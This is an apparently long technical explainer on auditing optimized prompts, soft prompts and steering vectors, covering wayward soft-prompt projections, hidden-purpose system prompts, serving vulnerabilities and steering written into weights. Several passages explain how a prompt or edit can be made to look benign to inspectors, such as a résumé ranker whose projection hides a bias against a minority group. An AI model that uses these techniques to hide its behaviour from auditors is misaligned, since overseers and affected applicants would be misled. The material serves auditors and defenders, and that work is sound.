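| Run a probe | Reading activations | Whether the prompt resembles known optimized ones |
| Set activations to zero | Changing activations | Whether particular internal numbers matter to the output |

Translation is the least certain of these. Duan and colleagues' search selected for strings that translate back well, and other twins may not.

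An auditor can also use a perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. The filter can run on any open model, so the auditor doesn't need access to the deployed one. It would catch many twins, though it might also flag part numbers and source code.

### Readable text with a hidden purpose

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, trace the gibberish to something missing from the score. It rewards prompts that make the target text likely but ignores how likely the prompt itself is as a piece of language. Bayes' rule includes both:

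$$P(p \mid d) \propto P(d \mid p)\, P(p)$$

The method samples prompts from this distribution, starting from a question written by a model trained to work backward from answers. Tests on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model used 371 questions and answers. The prompts were mostly readable, and a language-model judge preferred them to prompts from three gradient searches in 329 cases.

An auditor who uses this method to turn a garbled prompt into a readable one can get a prompt with the wrong purpose. For the answer "Sebastian Vettel", the original question was who won the 2018 French Grand Prix in Formula 1. The recovered prompt asks, in awkward English, for the most professional racing driver of the current century. Many questions have the same short answer, and the method returns a plausible one. A hundred long documents would narrow the choice much more than a single name.

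Readable prompts can also be designed to hide their purpose. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write system prompts about things like rituals and night watches, and a filter rejected any that used words related to the task. The search kept the prompts that best produced a chosen behavior, based only on the target model's replies. On a set of graduate-level science questions, one such prompt made Qwen3.5-27B choose option A 99.7% of the time, compared with 92.2% for the plain instruction "Always pick the first answer."

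The prompts were more closely related to the behavior than the name suggests. The instructions for writing them suggested hints such as "the initial path is the only path", which a careful reader might notice. Disguised prompts also worked less well on harder targets. The same model gave a prime number 66% of the time when told outright to always do so, but only 15% of the time with the best disguised prompt. When Batorski and colleagues had the generator write mostly meaningless strings instead, the strings matched the readable prompts on accuracy, but the best one produced option A only 57% of the time.

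A perplexity filter would probably pass a fluent prompt about a night watch. An auditor with text access could still catch the bias by shuffling the answer options and counting how often the model picks the first one.

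## Soft prompts whose nearest words say something else

An auditor who receives a garbled hard prompt at least has the tokens that the model processed. A soft prompt contains only vectors, which the auditor must turn into words. The most common way is projection, which replaces each vector with the nearest real token. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) showed that the resulting text can be unrelated to the task. The researchers fitted soft prompts that solved a task almost as well as the best ones of the same length, but whose nearest tokens spelled out an unrelated text chosen in advance.

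### Projection

For row $s_i$ of a soft prompt, Khashabi and colleagues pick the token $w$ in the vocabulary $V$ whose embedding $e_w$ has the largest dot product with that row:

$$\text{proj}(s_i) = \arg\max_{w \in V} \; s_i \cdot e_w$$

The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It tends to be large when the vectors point in similar directions. Other researchers use the distance or the angle between them.

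Each token has one embedding, but infinitely many vectors project to that token, so the token alone does not identify the original vector.

With ordinary soft prompts, the projected text is usually nonsense, which readers are less likely to trust than a fluent sentence. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fitted prompts of 100 vectors for yes-or-no reading questions, and the nearest tokens included many Romanian words with "yes" scattered among them. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, fitted four prompts for adding or multiplying numbers, and all 40 vectors had the same nearest token, a rare musical symbol.

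### Tying a soft prompt to an unrelated text

To get a fluent but false projection, Khashabi and colleagues added a second term to the usual training objective:

$$\tilde{S} = \arg\min_{S} \; \ell(S; D) + \gamma \, \frac{\lVert S - E(t) \rVert^2}{L}$$

Here $\ell(S; D)$ is the model's loss on the task's examples $D$ when the soft prompt $S$ accompanies each input, and $E(t)$ is the embeddings of the chosen text $t$, which has $L$ tokens. The second term grows as the soft prompt moves away from those embeddings, and $\gamma$ sets the term's weight. At $\gamma = 0$ this is ordinary soft prompt fitting. A very large $\gamma$ would keep the prompt at the text's own embeddings, where it solves the task no better than the text does. They found 0.01 to be a reasonable compromise for every task.

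They used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and five classification tasks. The 62 chosen texts were 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large training corpus. Each search started at the chosen text's embeddings and ran for 2,000 steps. For comparison, they fitted a prompt of the same length from the same starting point with $\gamma = 0$. The last column shows how closely the projected words matched the chosen text. A score of 94% usually means one wrong word.

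| Task | Accuracy, unconstrained (%) | Accuracy, tied to an unrelated text (%) | Match with the text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, two classes | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| Movie reviews, five classes | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

Accuracy was lower than with the unconstrained prompts by 2% or less on four tasks and by 2.3% on the last. One of the prompts for sorting reviews into five classes scored 50.5%, and its nearest tokens were a line of C++ code that keeps a number within a range. The paper also illustrates a prompt for classifying sentiment whose nearest tokens form an instruction to flip the sentiment.

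When a projection was slightly off, the stray word sometimes revealed the task. "Category" appeared in a prompt for sorting news, and "terrible", one of the five class labels, in prompts for reviews. Other stray words, such as "Messi", revealed nothing about the task. Very short texts were hard to imitate. The match fell below 60% for texts of four tokens but was nearly perfect from about 14 tokens.

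Khashabi and colleagues then trained prompts whose nearest words accurately described the tasks. These prompts lost an average of 1.6% in accuracy, about the same as the 1.5% lost by prompts tied to unrelated texts. A projection that correctly describes the task is therefore weak evidence about how the prompt works, since a false description could be produced with about the same loss of accuracy.

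### Why larger models were more wayward

On two-class movie reviews, tying the prompt to an unrelated text reduced accuracy less in larger models. The relative loss was 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), 0.5% to 0.7% for the two middle sizes, and 0.2% for the largest (1.5 billion).

A whole region of vectors projects to each token, so a soft prompt can move within those regions without changing its projection. Khashabi and colleagues suggest that larger models can get more varied behavior out of the same region because they have more layers, and a deeper network can turn a small difference in its input into a large difference in its output. This is more an intuition than a tested mechanism. The larger GPT-2 models are also wider, so the comparison can't separate the effect of depth from that of width. All four models are tiny by current standards, and if the trend continues,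 projection will be least reliable on the models that companies now deploy.

The paper describes how a company could exploit this. It could sell a soft prompt that ranks résumés but puts applicants from a minority group lower. To reassure customers, it could show them the projection, which describes a fair ranking task. Customers who tried a few résumés, none from that group, would not notice the bias.

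### Running the projected text

One way to check the projected text is to run it as an ordinary prompt. It often doesn't have the same effect as the soft prompt. In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023), soft prompts fitted on the model BERT answered 48.26% of factual queries correctly, and their projections answered 1.21%. The Carnegie Mellon and Apple team had more success projecting prompts of one to three vectors for finding objects in images. On six of eight datasets, the projected tokens still beat the model without a prompt, keeping about a third of the soft prompt's gain.

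This check requires only text access to the model and some test examples, and it would immediately expose the line of C++ code. It can't fully clear a prompt, because the projected text might match the soft prompt on the test examples but behave differently on other inputs. In the résumé case, the examples would have to include applicants from the minority group.

### Having the model describe its own prompt

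Later methods ask the model for a description instead of looking up tokens one at a time. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, call theirs InSPEcT. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the soft prompt and save the activations at the prompt's positions at one layer.
2. Write a second prompt in plain text that lists several task descriptions with their class labels. End it with placeholder tokens, one for each vector in the soft prompt.
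3. Run the model on this text and, at a chosen layer, replace the placeholders' activations with the saved ones.
4. Let the model continue the list. The continuation is the description.

They tested it on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with four of the five tasks that Khashabi and colleagues had used. They left out the question-type task because its soft prompts were inaccurate and hard to interpret. The best descriptions included every class label and scored 0.8 to 0.9, out of a maximum of 1, for word overlap with reference descriptions. One news prompt produced "Sports? Technology? Business? World?" Descriptions tended to improve as the soft prompt became more accurate, and longer prompts gave clearer ones. Many descriptions from early in training were unclear.

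InSPEcT also revealed some flaws in how soft prompts solved a task. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first. Some words are known shortcuts because they hint at the label. For example, "outside" is more common in pairs where the second sentence follows. Ramati and colleagues asked the model what features the soft prompt used for each label, and shortcut words started to appear in the answers as training went on. When an answer contained such a word, the model also tended to overpredict the label linked to it. An auditor could use these answers to decide which biases to test for.

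Ramati and colleagues point out that the descriptions don't replace the soft prompt, because the model may not produce the right labels when it receives them as instructions. The method also needs access to read and change the model's activations.

A simpler approach is to ask the model what the soft prompt says. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) put the soft prompt where the system prompt goes and asked the model to reply with only its system prompt. It then searched the replies for the sentences that, used as a prompt, best helped the model predict the training data.

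The model's answer depends heavily on how the question is worded. When the Carnegie Mellon and Apple team asked about the arithmetic prompts alone, the model produced fragments of Hebrew, Greek and other scripts. When they placed two numbers after the soft prompt, as in training, and asked what the task was, it often named the operation correctly. With one prompt, the model added single-digit numbers with 96% accuracy but often described the task as completing a sequence. So high accuracy on the task doesn't guarantee an accurate description of it, even if the two usually improve together.

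A description of a soft prompt also needs to be tested against a control. The same team turned soft prompts for finding objects into written instructions by having the model describe the objects in each training image and then summarize its descriptions. The instructions averaged 12.5 on a 100-point detection scale, against 14.7 for the soft prompts. When the team repeated the procedure without a soft prompt, the instructions scored 12.2. Nearly all of the 12.5 therefore came from the images and the procedure, though someone who saw only that score could easily have credited the soft prompt.

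Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained the embedding of one new word to stand for a concept and had the model explain the word. They then put the explanation alone into a prompt and measured whether it produced the concept. Some explanations worked even though they contained what Hewitt and colleagues call machine-only synonyms, words that strike people as unrelated to the concept. An explanation can therefore pass this test and still mislead a human reader.

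### Training a translator

In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained models to translate soft prompts into text. They built 5,500 small classification datasets, each with five related labels such as piano, violin and drum, and fitted a 20-vector soft prompt to each. They then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write out the labels from the 20 vectors. They trained a second translator on 539 more varied tasks, with the written task instructions as the target.

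On new classification datasets, the first translator recovered 80% of the labels on average. Its F1 score, which also penalizes wrong extra labels, was 0.68. InSPEcT recovered none. InSPEcT depends on a good choice of two layers, and most of the 1,024 possible pairs in Llama-3.1-8B produce nonsense.

For the varied tasks, Kongsomjit and colleagues used each translation as a prompt and compared the model's answers with the correct ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the translations scored 0.22 and the soft prompts 0.7, so the translations kept about 32% of the soft prompts' performance, compared with 13% for InSPEcT's text. The 32% is a harsh measure of the translations, because the original human-written instructions scored only around 0.2 on the training tasks. It may be impossible for any short instruction to reproduce much of what a soft prompt adds. About 84% of the translations did at least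 as well as a generic prompt with no information about the task.

The second translator's failures are harder to spot than gibberish. For the five-class movie reviews, which it had never seen, it wrote a fluent instruction to sort sentences into "INVITATION", "RETWEET" and "INFO". For news topics, it named the four real categories but added entertainment and health. It recovered at least some of the true labels on six of seven unfamiliar datasets, but a reader couldn't tell from the text alone on which dataset it had recovered none.

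The translator also describes the task but not how the prompt solves it, because its training targets contained only task descriptions. It might well translate the résumé prompt as "rank these applicants by merit". Kongsomjit and colleagues expect to need a new translator for each base model. They trained theirs on soft prompts fitted in the ordinary way. Somebody who wanted to hide a prompt's purpose could perhaps add a term to the prompt's training objective that penalizes accurate translations, much as Khashabi and colleagues added one for the nearest tokens.

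### Readability during fitting

Patel and colleagues tried to make readability part of the search. They set two separate requirements: the text has to be understandable, and it has to reflect what the prompt does. A wayward prompt can meet the first without meeting the second. Limiting the search to real tokens meets the second automatically, so they worked with hard prompts and added a penalty for unnatural text.

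On two-class movie reviews with a small GPT-2 model, the best five-token prompt was 81% accurate without the penalty and 71% accurate with it. With 15 tokens, accuracy fell from 78% to 69%. The penalty produced prompts that scored as more natural but were still meaningless. For example, "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" became "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely". The study measured a trade-off for hard prompts on small models, and its penalty was a poor stand-in for readability.

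### What a developer can rely on now

A developer can use these descriptions as leads but not as documentation. To test a description, the developer can run it as a prompt on the most important inputs and compare the results with those from the soft prompt and from a control made without the soft prompt. If the description fails to reproduce the behavior, it leaves something out. If it succeeds, the developer should consider deploying the text itself, which others can read and which can also be used with other models. The translations that Kongsomjit and colleagues tested worked at least as well on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a closed model.

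When only the soft prompt is good enough, the best evidence of its purpose is the data and the objective used to fit it. Anyone who read the training code would easily see the second term in Khashabi and colleagues' objective, but that term leaves no such obvious trace in the matrix.

### Servers that accept embeddings

Support for embedding input, which a soft prompt needs, has grown. An older version of the vLLM manual lists it only for the interface without a chat template, while the current version also lists it for the chat interface. A chat request can place vectors in any message, before, after or between pieces of text, so an auditor who checks only the system prompt could miss a soft prompt in a user message.

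The feature has also caused security problems. OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), a public vulnerability record, reports that vLLM's developers responded to one flaw by turning embedding input off by default, which left the flaw in place for anyone who turned embedding input on. NVD's *CVE-2026-56340*, from the US government's vulnerability database, describes a related flaw in versions from 0.10.2 up to but not including 0.13.0. The server didn't properly check the format of incoming data, so an attacker could crash it with a malformed matrix. An operator can reduce the risk by accepting only text from users and having its own software add the stored soft prompt.

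NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* also recommends embedding input for privacy, since a client can convert sensitive text to vectors before sending it. This gives little protection from whoever runs the server, because each vector of ordinary text is an exact row of the embedding matrix. The server's owner can recover each token by looking up the nearest row, although the same lookup misleads people about soft prompts.

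### Moving a soft prompt to another model

A soft prompt also works in another model of the same width, but it loses much of its effect there. The Carnegie Mellon and Apple team loaded prompts fitted on Qwen3-VL-8B unchanged into the newer Qwen3.5-9B. The average detection score rose from 9.9 to 10.7, compared with 14.7 for the same prompts on their original model. Scores improved on 13 datasets and fell on seven. On the new model, the vectors still scored higher than their written descriptions for 18 of the 20 datasets.

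Converting a soft prompt can help it work on another model. *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a trained function that maps vectors from one model's embedding space into another's. *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* (2023) uses tokens shared by both models as landmarks. The method records how similar each vector is to the landmarks in the first model, then searches for a vector with the same similarities in the second. *PromptEmbedder* (2026) trains a matrix that converts vectors between models of different widths.

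Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs*, designed a conversion for an operator who has private data and a provider who won't share its model. The provider first trains a much smaller model to imitate the large one, which it does only once, and gives it to the operator. The operator fits a soft prompt on the small model and sends back the matrix. The provider then fits a new prompt for the large model, using the operator's prompt as a guide and public text in place of the private data. The objective has two parts:

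$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_1 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_2$$

$\mathcal{L}_1$ measures how much the two models' predictions differ when each has its own prompt. $\mathcal{L}_2$ compares how much each prompt changes its model's predictions. $\mathcal{L}_2$ matters because the small model is weak, and a large model that only copied its predictions would copy its mistakes. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

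They tested this on Llama 2 7B, whose 32 layers they compressed to two. The table gives accuracy with the better of two public datasets.

| Task | No prompt (%) | Small model's prompt, unconverted (%) | Converted prompt (%) | Prompt fitted on the large model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 78.7 | 55.3 | 90.0 | 94.8 |
| Tweets | 44.5 | 41.7 | 61.2 | 72.0 |
| News | 76.6 | 54.2 | 86.7 | 93.5 |
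| Opinions | 53.1 | 33.0 | 87.4 | 92.4 |

Without conversion, the prompt was worse than no prompt on every task. Conversion recovered 60% to 87% of the gain from a prompt fitted on the large model, but the result depended on the public data. On the opinion task, accuracy fell to 76.2% with a different public dataset, below the 83.8% that the small model reached with its own prompt. The provider has no private data to check this with, so the operator has to test the converted prompt. Gains were smaller when the model had to write an answer. When the task was to name a film's director from a description, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 75.7%, while a prompt fitted on the large model reached 92.3%.

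The matrix that the operator sends can also reveal a little about the private data. Wang and colleagues tested prompts fitted on a smaller model, RoBERTa, with an attack that guesses whether a given example was in the fitting data. On movie reviews the attack scored 0.561 (chance is 0.5), and adding calibrated noise during fitting lowered the score to 0.526. An operator who gives a soft prompt to an auditor takes the same small risk.

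After conversion, there are two matrices to document, the operator's and the provider's. The large model uses only the provider's matrix, which the operator may never see. To trace a behavior back to its source, an auditor would need both matrices, the small model, the public data and the value of $\alpha$.

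## Steering vectors offered through a hosted service

An ordinary text API doesn't let customers steer the model, but the company running it can do so for them. Since 2024, several hosts have offered steering to users who don't have the model's weights, and the amount of control they give varies widely.

### From Golden Gate Claude to Neuronpedia

In May 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put a version of Claude 3 Sonnet online that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Its researchers had found millions of features, patterns of activation that appear when the model processes a particular concept. One appeared whenever text or an image involved the bridge, and the company increased its strength. When users asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The demonstration, called Golden Gate Claude, lasted 24 hours.

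Anthropic chose both the feature and its strength. Users could turn on the demonstration by clicking a logo, and they saw only the replies. Anthropic said it had changed the model's activations and had not used a system prompt or fine-tuning, but nobody could have confirmed this from the chat. A system prompt telling the model to always mention the bridge might have had much the same effect. *On representation steering* reports that steering vectors lag behind simple prompts on AxBench, a benchmark for making models bring up a given concept. Anthropic was open about its method here, but it later hid its use of steering for Claude Fable 5's safeguards.

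Anthropic also invited developers to apply for an experimental steering API that let them adjust features themselves. It offered a subset of Claude's features, along with documentation and example code. Testers had to agree not to use the API in products or to bypass Claude's ethical training. Anthropic could monitor their requests and withdraw access for any reason. Because Claude's weights are not public, a tester who lost access could not have repeated an experiment elsewhere. Anthropic warned on the sign-up form that the API might end at any time, and it is unclear whether anyone can still use it.

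Ember, from the interpretability company Goodfire, offered steering on two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Its features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

$$h \approx c + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Here $c$ is a fixed vector, $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $f_i(h)$ is that feature's activation, which is zero for most features. The server turns up a feature by adding more of $d_i$, so every entry in the dictionary can serve as a steering vector.

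Goodfire trained the dictionary, and the user picked the features and their strengths. Alternatively, the user could type a short description, and a function called Auto Steer would pick them. Ember could also make steering conditional. In Goodfire's example, the software detected a pattern typical of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past safety training, and then turned up the model's refusal feature. Because both models have public weights, an outsider with the same feature directions could have checked Ember's results on another copy of the model. Goodfire promised to publish the autoencoders. It is unclear whether the hosted service still runs.

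Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of open models, is still running and gives users the most control. They can search for a feature by its description or upload their own vector, as Neuronpedia's *Steering* explains. The site shows the default and steered replies side by side. Users can also fix the random seed to reproduce an output and share a link to the saved chat. The limit is 240 requests an hour.

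| Service | Who chose the vectors | What the user could see and change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Claude | Anthropic | Replies only; one switch | Ended after 24 hours |
| Anthropic's steering API | The tester, from Anthropic's subset | Settings of the offered features | Unclear |
| Ember | The user or Auto Steer, from Goodfire's features | Features, strengths and conditions | Unclear |
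| Neuronpedia | The user, including uploaded vectors | Vector, layer, strength and method; both replies | Running |

An uploaded vector on Neuronpedia comes with a model, a layer, a default strength and a "hook", which specifies the exact point in the layer where the server adds it. This is most of the minimum record for a steering vector, but it still leaves out the steering method. Neuronpedia offers three. For a vector $v$ of length one and a strength $\alpha$, they are:

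$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)(v \cdot h)\,v$$

$$h' = h - \max(0,\; v \cdot h - \alpha)\,v$$

The top formula adds the same multiple of $v$ to every token's activation. The middle one scales the activation's existing component along $v$, so the change depends on the input. The bottom one caps that component, so it changes the activation only when the component exceeds a limit. With the same vector and strength, the three can produce very different text.

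None of these users needed weights or gradients. Steering requires only that someone can change the model's activations, and a host can let users do this on terms it chooses. To fit a new vector, users of an open model can compute activations on another copy, but users of a closed model depend on what the host provides.

### Steering one request in a shared batch

On a busy server, an engine such as vLLM gathers tokens from many users' requests into a batch at each step and runs them through the layers together. If the server added a vector to the whole batch, it would steer the responses to all of those requests.

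Suppose three requests share a step. Request A has just arrived, so the engine processes its five prompt tokens, while B and C are each generating one token. At layer 20 the activations form a table of seven rows, with 4,096 numbers in each:

| Rows | Request | Steering in the request | What the server adds to each row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | A | Vector $v_A$, coefficient 3 | $3v_A$ |
| 6 | B | None | Nothing |
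| 7 | C | Vector $v_C$, coefficient −2 | $-2v_C$ |

The batch changes at every step, so the server has to keep track of which rows belong to which request. vLLM-Lens reads this from the engine's records, which hold each request's ID and the position where its tokens start. It then adds each vector only to the rows of the request that specified it. When a layer is split across several GPUs, it does this on each of them. The IBM plug-in by Ko and colleagues likewise keeps track of the settings that arrive with each request.

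Attention, the step in which tokens exchange information, stays within a request, so C's vector can't affect B's reply unless there is a mistake in the row boundaries. A log of the settings each customer requested would not reveal such a mistake, which is a reason to test the server with a steered and an unsteered request in the same batch.

### What it costs

*On representation steering* estimates that steering a model with 7 billion parameters adds about 0.0002% to the computation for each generated token. Even a 400-token prompt instruction adds well under 1% once the conversation reaches a few thousand tokens, so saving computation is a weak reason to choose a vector over a prompt.

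The larger difficulty has been in software. vLLM gets some of its speed by recording a sequence of GPU operations once and replaying it. Researchers usually steer with a hook, a piece of Python code that runs after a layer and edits its output. Replaying the recording skips the Python code, so these hooks work only when the engine runs in a slower mode. Version 1 of the IBM plug-in includes the steering operation in the recording, and Ko and colleagues report only a small slowdown.

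In *vLLM.hook*, a slide presentation for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ko and Chen (2026) timed an earlier version on Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini model. The test took about 2.7 seconds on vLLM, both with and without steering. With steering, it took 25.1 seconds on Hugging Face Transformers, a library many researchers use. On this test, a company that had to switch from vLLM to Transformers in order to steer would have needed roughly nine times as much computing time.

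The slides also report a survey of more than 600 papers from six AI conferences between 2023 and June 2026. On a measure labeled "programmability", vLLM scored 12.23% with its existing feature for extracting internal states, and the IBM plug-in scored 100%. The slides don't define the measure, which is presumably the share of the papers' methods that each system could run. The perfect score should be treated with some caution because the surveyors were scoring their own product. The low score is more believable, since standard vLLM can't change activations. If that score is about right, most published methods that use a model's internals would not have run on one of the most popular serving engines. Auditors who ask for activation access may well have been told that the serving software doesn't support it, and plug-ins like these make that a weaker reason to refuse.

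### Writing a vector into the weights

A host that wants the same steering on every request doesn't need any of this software, because it can put the steering into the weights. Each layer of the model adds two updates to the residual stream. One comes from attention and the other from a block called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors from models, writes this as:

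$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + W^{\text{attn}}_{\ell} z^{\text{attn}}_{\ell} + W^{\text{mlp}}_{\ell} z^{\text{mlp}}_{\ell}$$

The $z$ terms are numbers the layer computes for the current token, and each $W$ is a matrix of fixed weights that turns them into an update. Steering only has to change one of these updates, so from here on $W$ and $z$ refer to the MLP of a single layer.

A constant push of $\alpha v$ after this layer changes $Wz$ to $Wz + \alpha v$. Many neural networks already add a fixed vector of this kind, called a bias term. If the host stores a bias $b = \alpha v$ in the model file, the model computes

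$$Wz + b = Wz + \alpha v$$

and gives the same output as the steered model, apart from rounding. A single bias can have a large effect. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), researchers trained steering vectors on two sets of math problems for each of four models. The vectors alone often matched the accuracy of models that had gone through full reinforcement learning.

When the push depends on the input, the host changes the matrix. It picks a second vector $r$, with one number for each entry of $z$, and adds the product of $v$ and $r$ to the weights:

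$$W' = W + v\,r^{\top}, \qquad W'z = Wz + (r \cdot z)\,v$$

The added matrix has rank one, so every column is a multiple of the same vector $v$. Adding it is the same as ordinary steering along $v$, except that the coefficient is $r \cdot z$, which the model recomputes for each token. Neuronpedia's multiplying method, applied to the MLP's output, is the special case $r = (\alpha - 1)W^{\top}v$.

More complicated steering can also be built into the weights. *WAQS* (2026) scores activations with a quadratic function and moves them along its gradient. The gradient of a quadratic function is linear, so the intervention is a matrix multiplication plus a constant, which the weights can include without adding computation to each request. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives a more general correspondence between weight updates and changes to activations, which holds to a first approximation.

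Neuronpedia's cap does not fit this scheme, because it applies only past a threshold. But MLP neurons can also act conditionally. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes each neuron as a steering vector gated by context, since it adds its activation times one fixed column of $W$ to the residual stream. An editor could perhaps imitate Ember's conditional steering by giving a neuron input weights that respond to jailbreaks and a column that points toward refusal. However, the weights can't store a separate setting for each customer, so everyone who uses that copy of the model gets the same steering.

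### GPT-6 Astra's edit to a small Qwen model

In a widely read experiment from November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at math without using gradients. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on the MATH-500 problem set rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* called this native editing of weights. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, pointed out that Astra wrote Python programs for the Qwen edit and could run the model on up to 50 batches of problems. It was easy to assume that Astra had worked from the raw numbers alone, because the paper also showed it identifying what much smaller networks did in that way.

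The small model's main trouble was that it got stuck repeating itself. It ran into the limit of 32,768 tokens on 93% of the MATH-500 problems. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, used Astra's published logs to reconstruct the fix:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. Each pair had a piece of productive reasoning and a version of it that looped.
2. It ran them through the model, averaged the activations at one layer over each kind of text, and subtracted. After scaling to length one, this gave the loop direction $v$.
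3. In layers 15 and 19, it measured how far each column $w_j$ of $W$ pointed along $v$, and subtracted a multiple $k$ of that part: $w_j' = w_j - k\,(v \cdot w_j)\,v$.
4. It tried different values of $k$ and different sets of columns on practice problems. It settled on $k = 6$ and the 64 columns in each layer that pushed hardest toward looping.

The first two steps are the usual way to compute a steering vector. Step 3 is the rank-one edit with $r_j = -k\,(v \cdot w_j)$ for the chosen columns and zero for the rest. At $k = 1$ a chosen column no longer pushes toward looping, and at $k = 6$ one that used to add 0.2 along $v$ subtracts 1.0. The full edit consists of 1,024 numbers for the direction and one for each of the 128 columns.

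In Astra's tests, editing every column at $k = 1$ raised accuracy on the practice problems from about 9% to 33%. As a control, the same kind of edit along a random direction reached only 12.5%. The final edit reached 55%.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), from the University of California San Diego, reached the same conclusion about the algebra in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*. They call the edit a special case of steering in which the strength depends linearly on the current activations. The edit worked even better when they trained $r$ and kept $v$ fixed. Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a competent human researcher would have followed the same steps. That seems right, but it doesn't make the result less useful for auditing, because it means many people could use the technique.

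Barry replaced most of Astra's search with a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem. It finds the smallest $r$ that pushes looping tokens away from $v$ by at least $\delta$ and moves productive tokens by at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_r \sum_j |r_j| \quad \text{subject to} \quad r \cdot z_t \le -\delta \;\;(t \text{ looping}), \qquad |r \cdot z_t| \le \varepsilon \;\;(t \text{ productive})$$

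In practice no $r$ meets every condition, so the program penalizes each violation. Minimizing the sum of absolute values leaves most entries at zero, so this step also selects which columns to use. Barry kept eight columns per layer. In the table, GSM8K is a set of school math problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Model | MATH-500 (%) | GSM8K (%) | IFEval (%) | Changed weights |
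|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.0 | 14.1 | 22.9 | 0 |
| Astra's edit | 50.9 | 68.2 | 61.9 | 130,188 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 51.7 | 69.6 | 59.7 | 16,291 |
| Linear program, direction from the model's own loops | 47.8 | 65.4 | 60.4 | 16,271 |

An edit that changed an eighth as many weights worked about as well, so the number of changed weights is a poor guide to how much the behavior changed. The two analyses differ on how much Astra's invented texts mattered. Wang and colleagues found them substantially better than the model's real output as a source for the direction, whereas Barry's direction from real output lost only about four points on math. Barry refitted $r$ for each direction, which may have made up some of the difference.

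The gains also depended on what the small model could already do. Astra failed to improve Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops. Reducing looping helped Qwen because it already had the underlying ability.

### What is left for an auditor

Once a steering vector is built into a model's weights, an auditor can no longer request the vector file or set the steering coefficient to zero. The edited model runs on standard vLLM, and the API returns its responses like those of any other model.

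An auditor who has both the edited and the original weights can subtract one from the other to get $v\,r^{\top}$. In the Qwen case, two matrices would differ, each in 64 columns, and every changed column would be a multiple of the same 1,024 numbers, which are the steering vector up to its scale. Dividing each $r_j$ by $v \cdot w_j$ would give about −6 every time, which would reveal the rule Astra used to set the strength. The auditor could then undo the edit and compare the two models, which is equivalent to the zero test. Running varied text through the model and noting where $r \cdot z$ is large would suggest what the edit responds to. The auditor would still lack the four pairs of texts used to make the vector, and so would have to infer its purpose.

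Without the original weights, some edits are easier to detect than others. A new bias term in a Llama model would stand out in the list of parameters, because the architecture normally has none there. If every column is edited at $k = 1$, then $v^{\top}W' = 0$ and the layer can no longer write anything along $v$, which a standard matrix decomposition would reveal. At $k = 6$, $v^{\top}W' = -5\,v^{\top}W$, so the layer can still write along $v$, and this stronger edit can be harder to notice.

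Subtracting one release's weights from another's also fails to isolate the steering if the developer fine-tuned the model in between, because almost every weight may differ. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned open model with the same neuron in its base version, and used the differences to find behaviors that training had introduced, including backdoors. This comparison requires the base model too, so a developer that edits its weights should keep the originals and record $v$, $r$, the layers and the source texts. An auditor could compare checksums of the weights at each release to detect a change, but not to identify it.

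An auditor with only text access can judge a model only by its behavior, and even comparing default and steered replies side by side can mislead. If a host builds a steering effect into the weights and then offers further steering, the "default" reply already includes the built-in effect. Anyone can check the default against the published weights for the open models on Neuronpedia, but only the host can do this for a closed model.

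## One steering vector that steers four tasks

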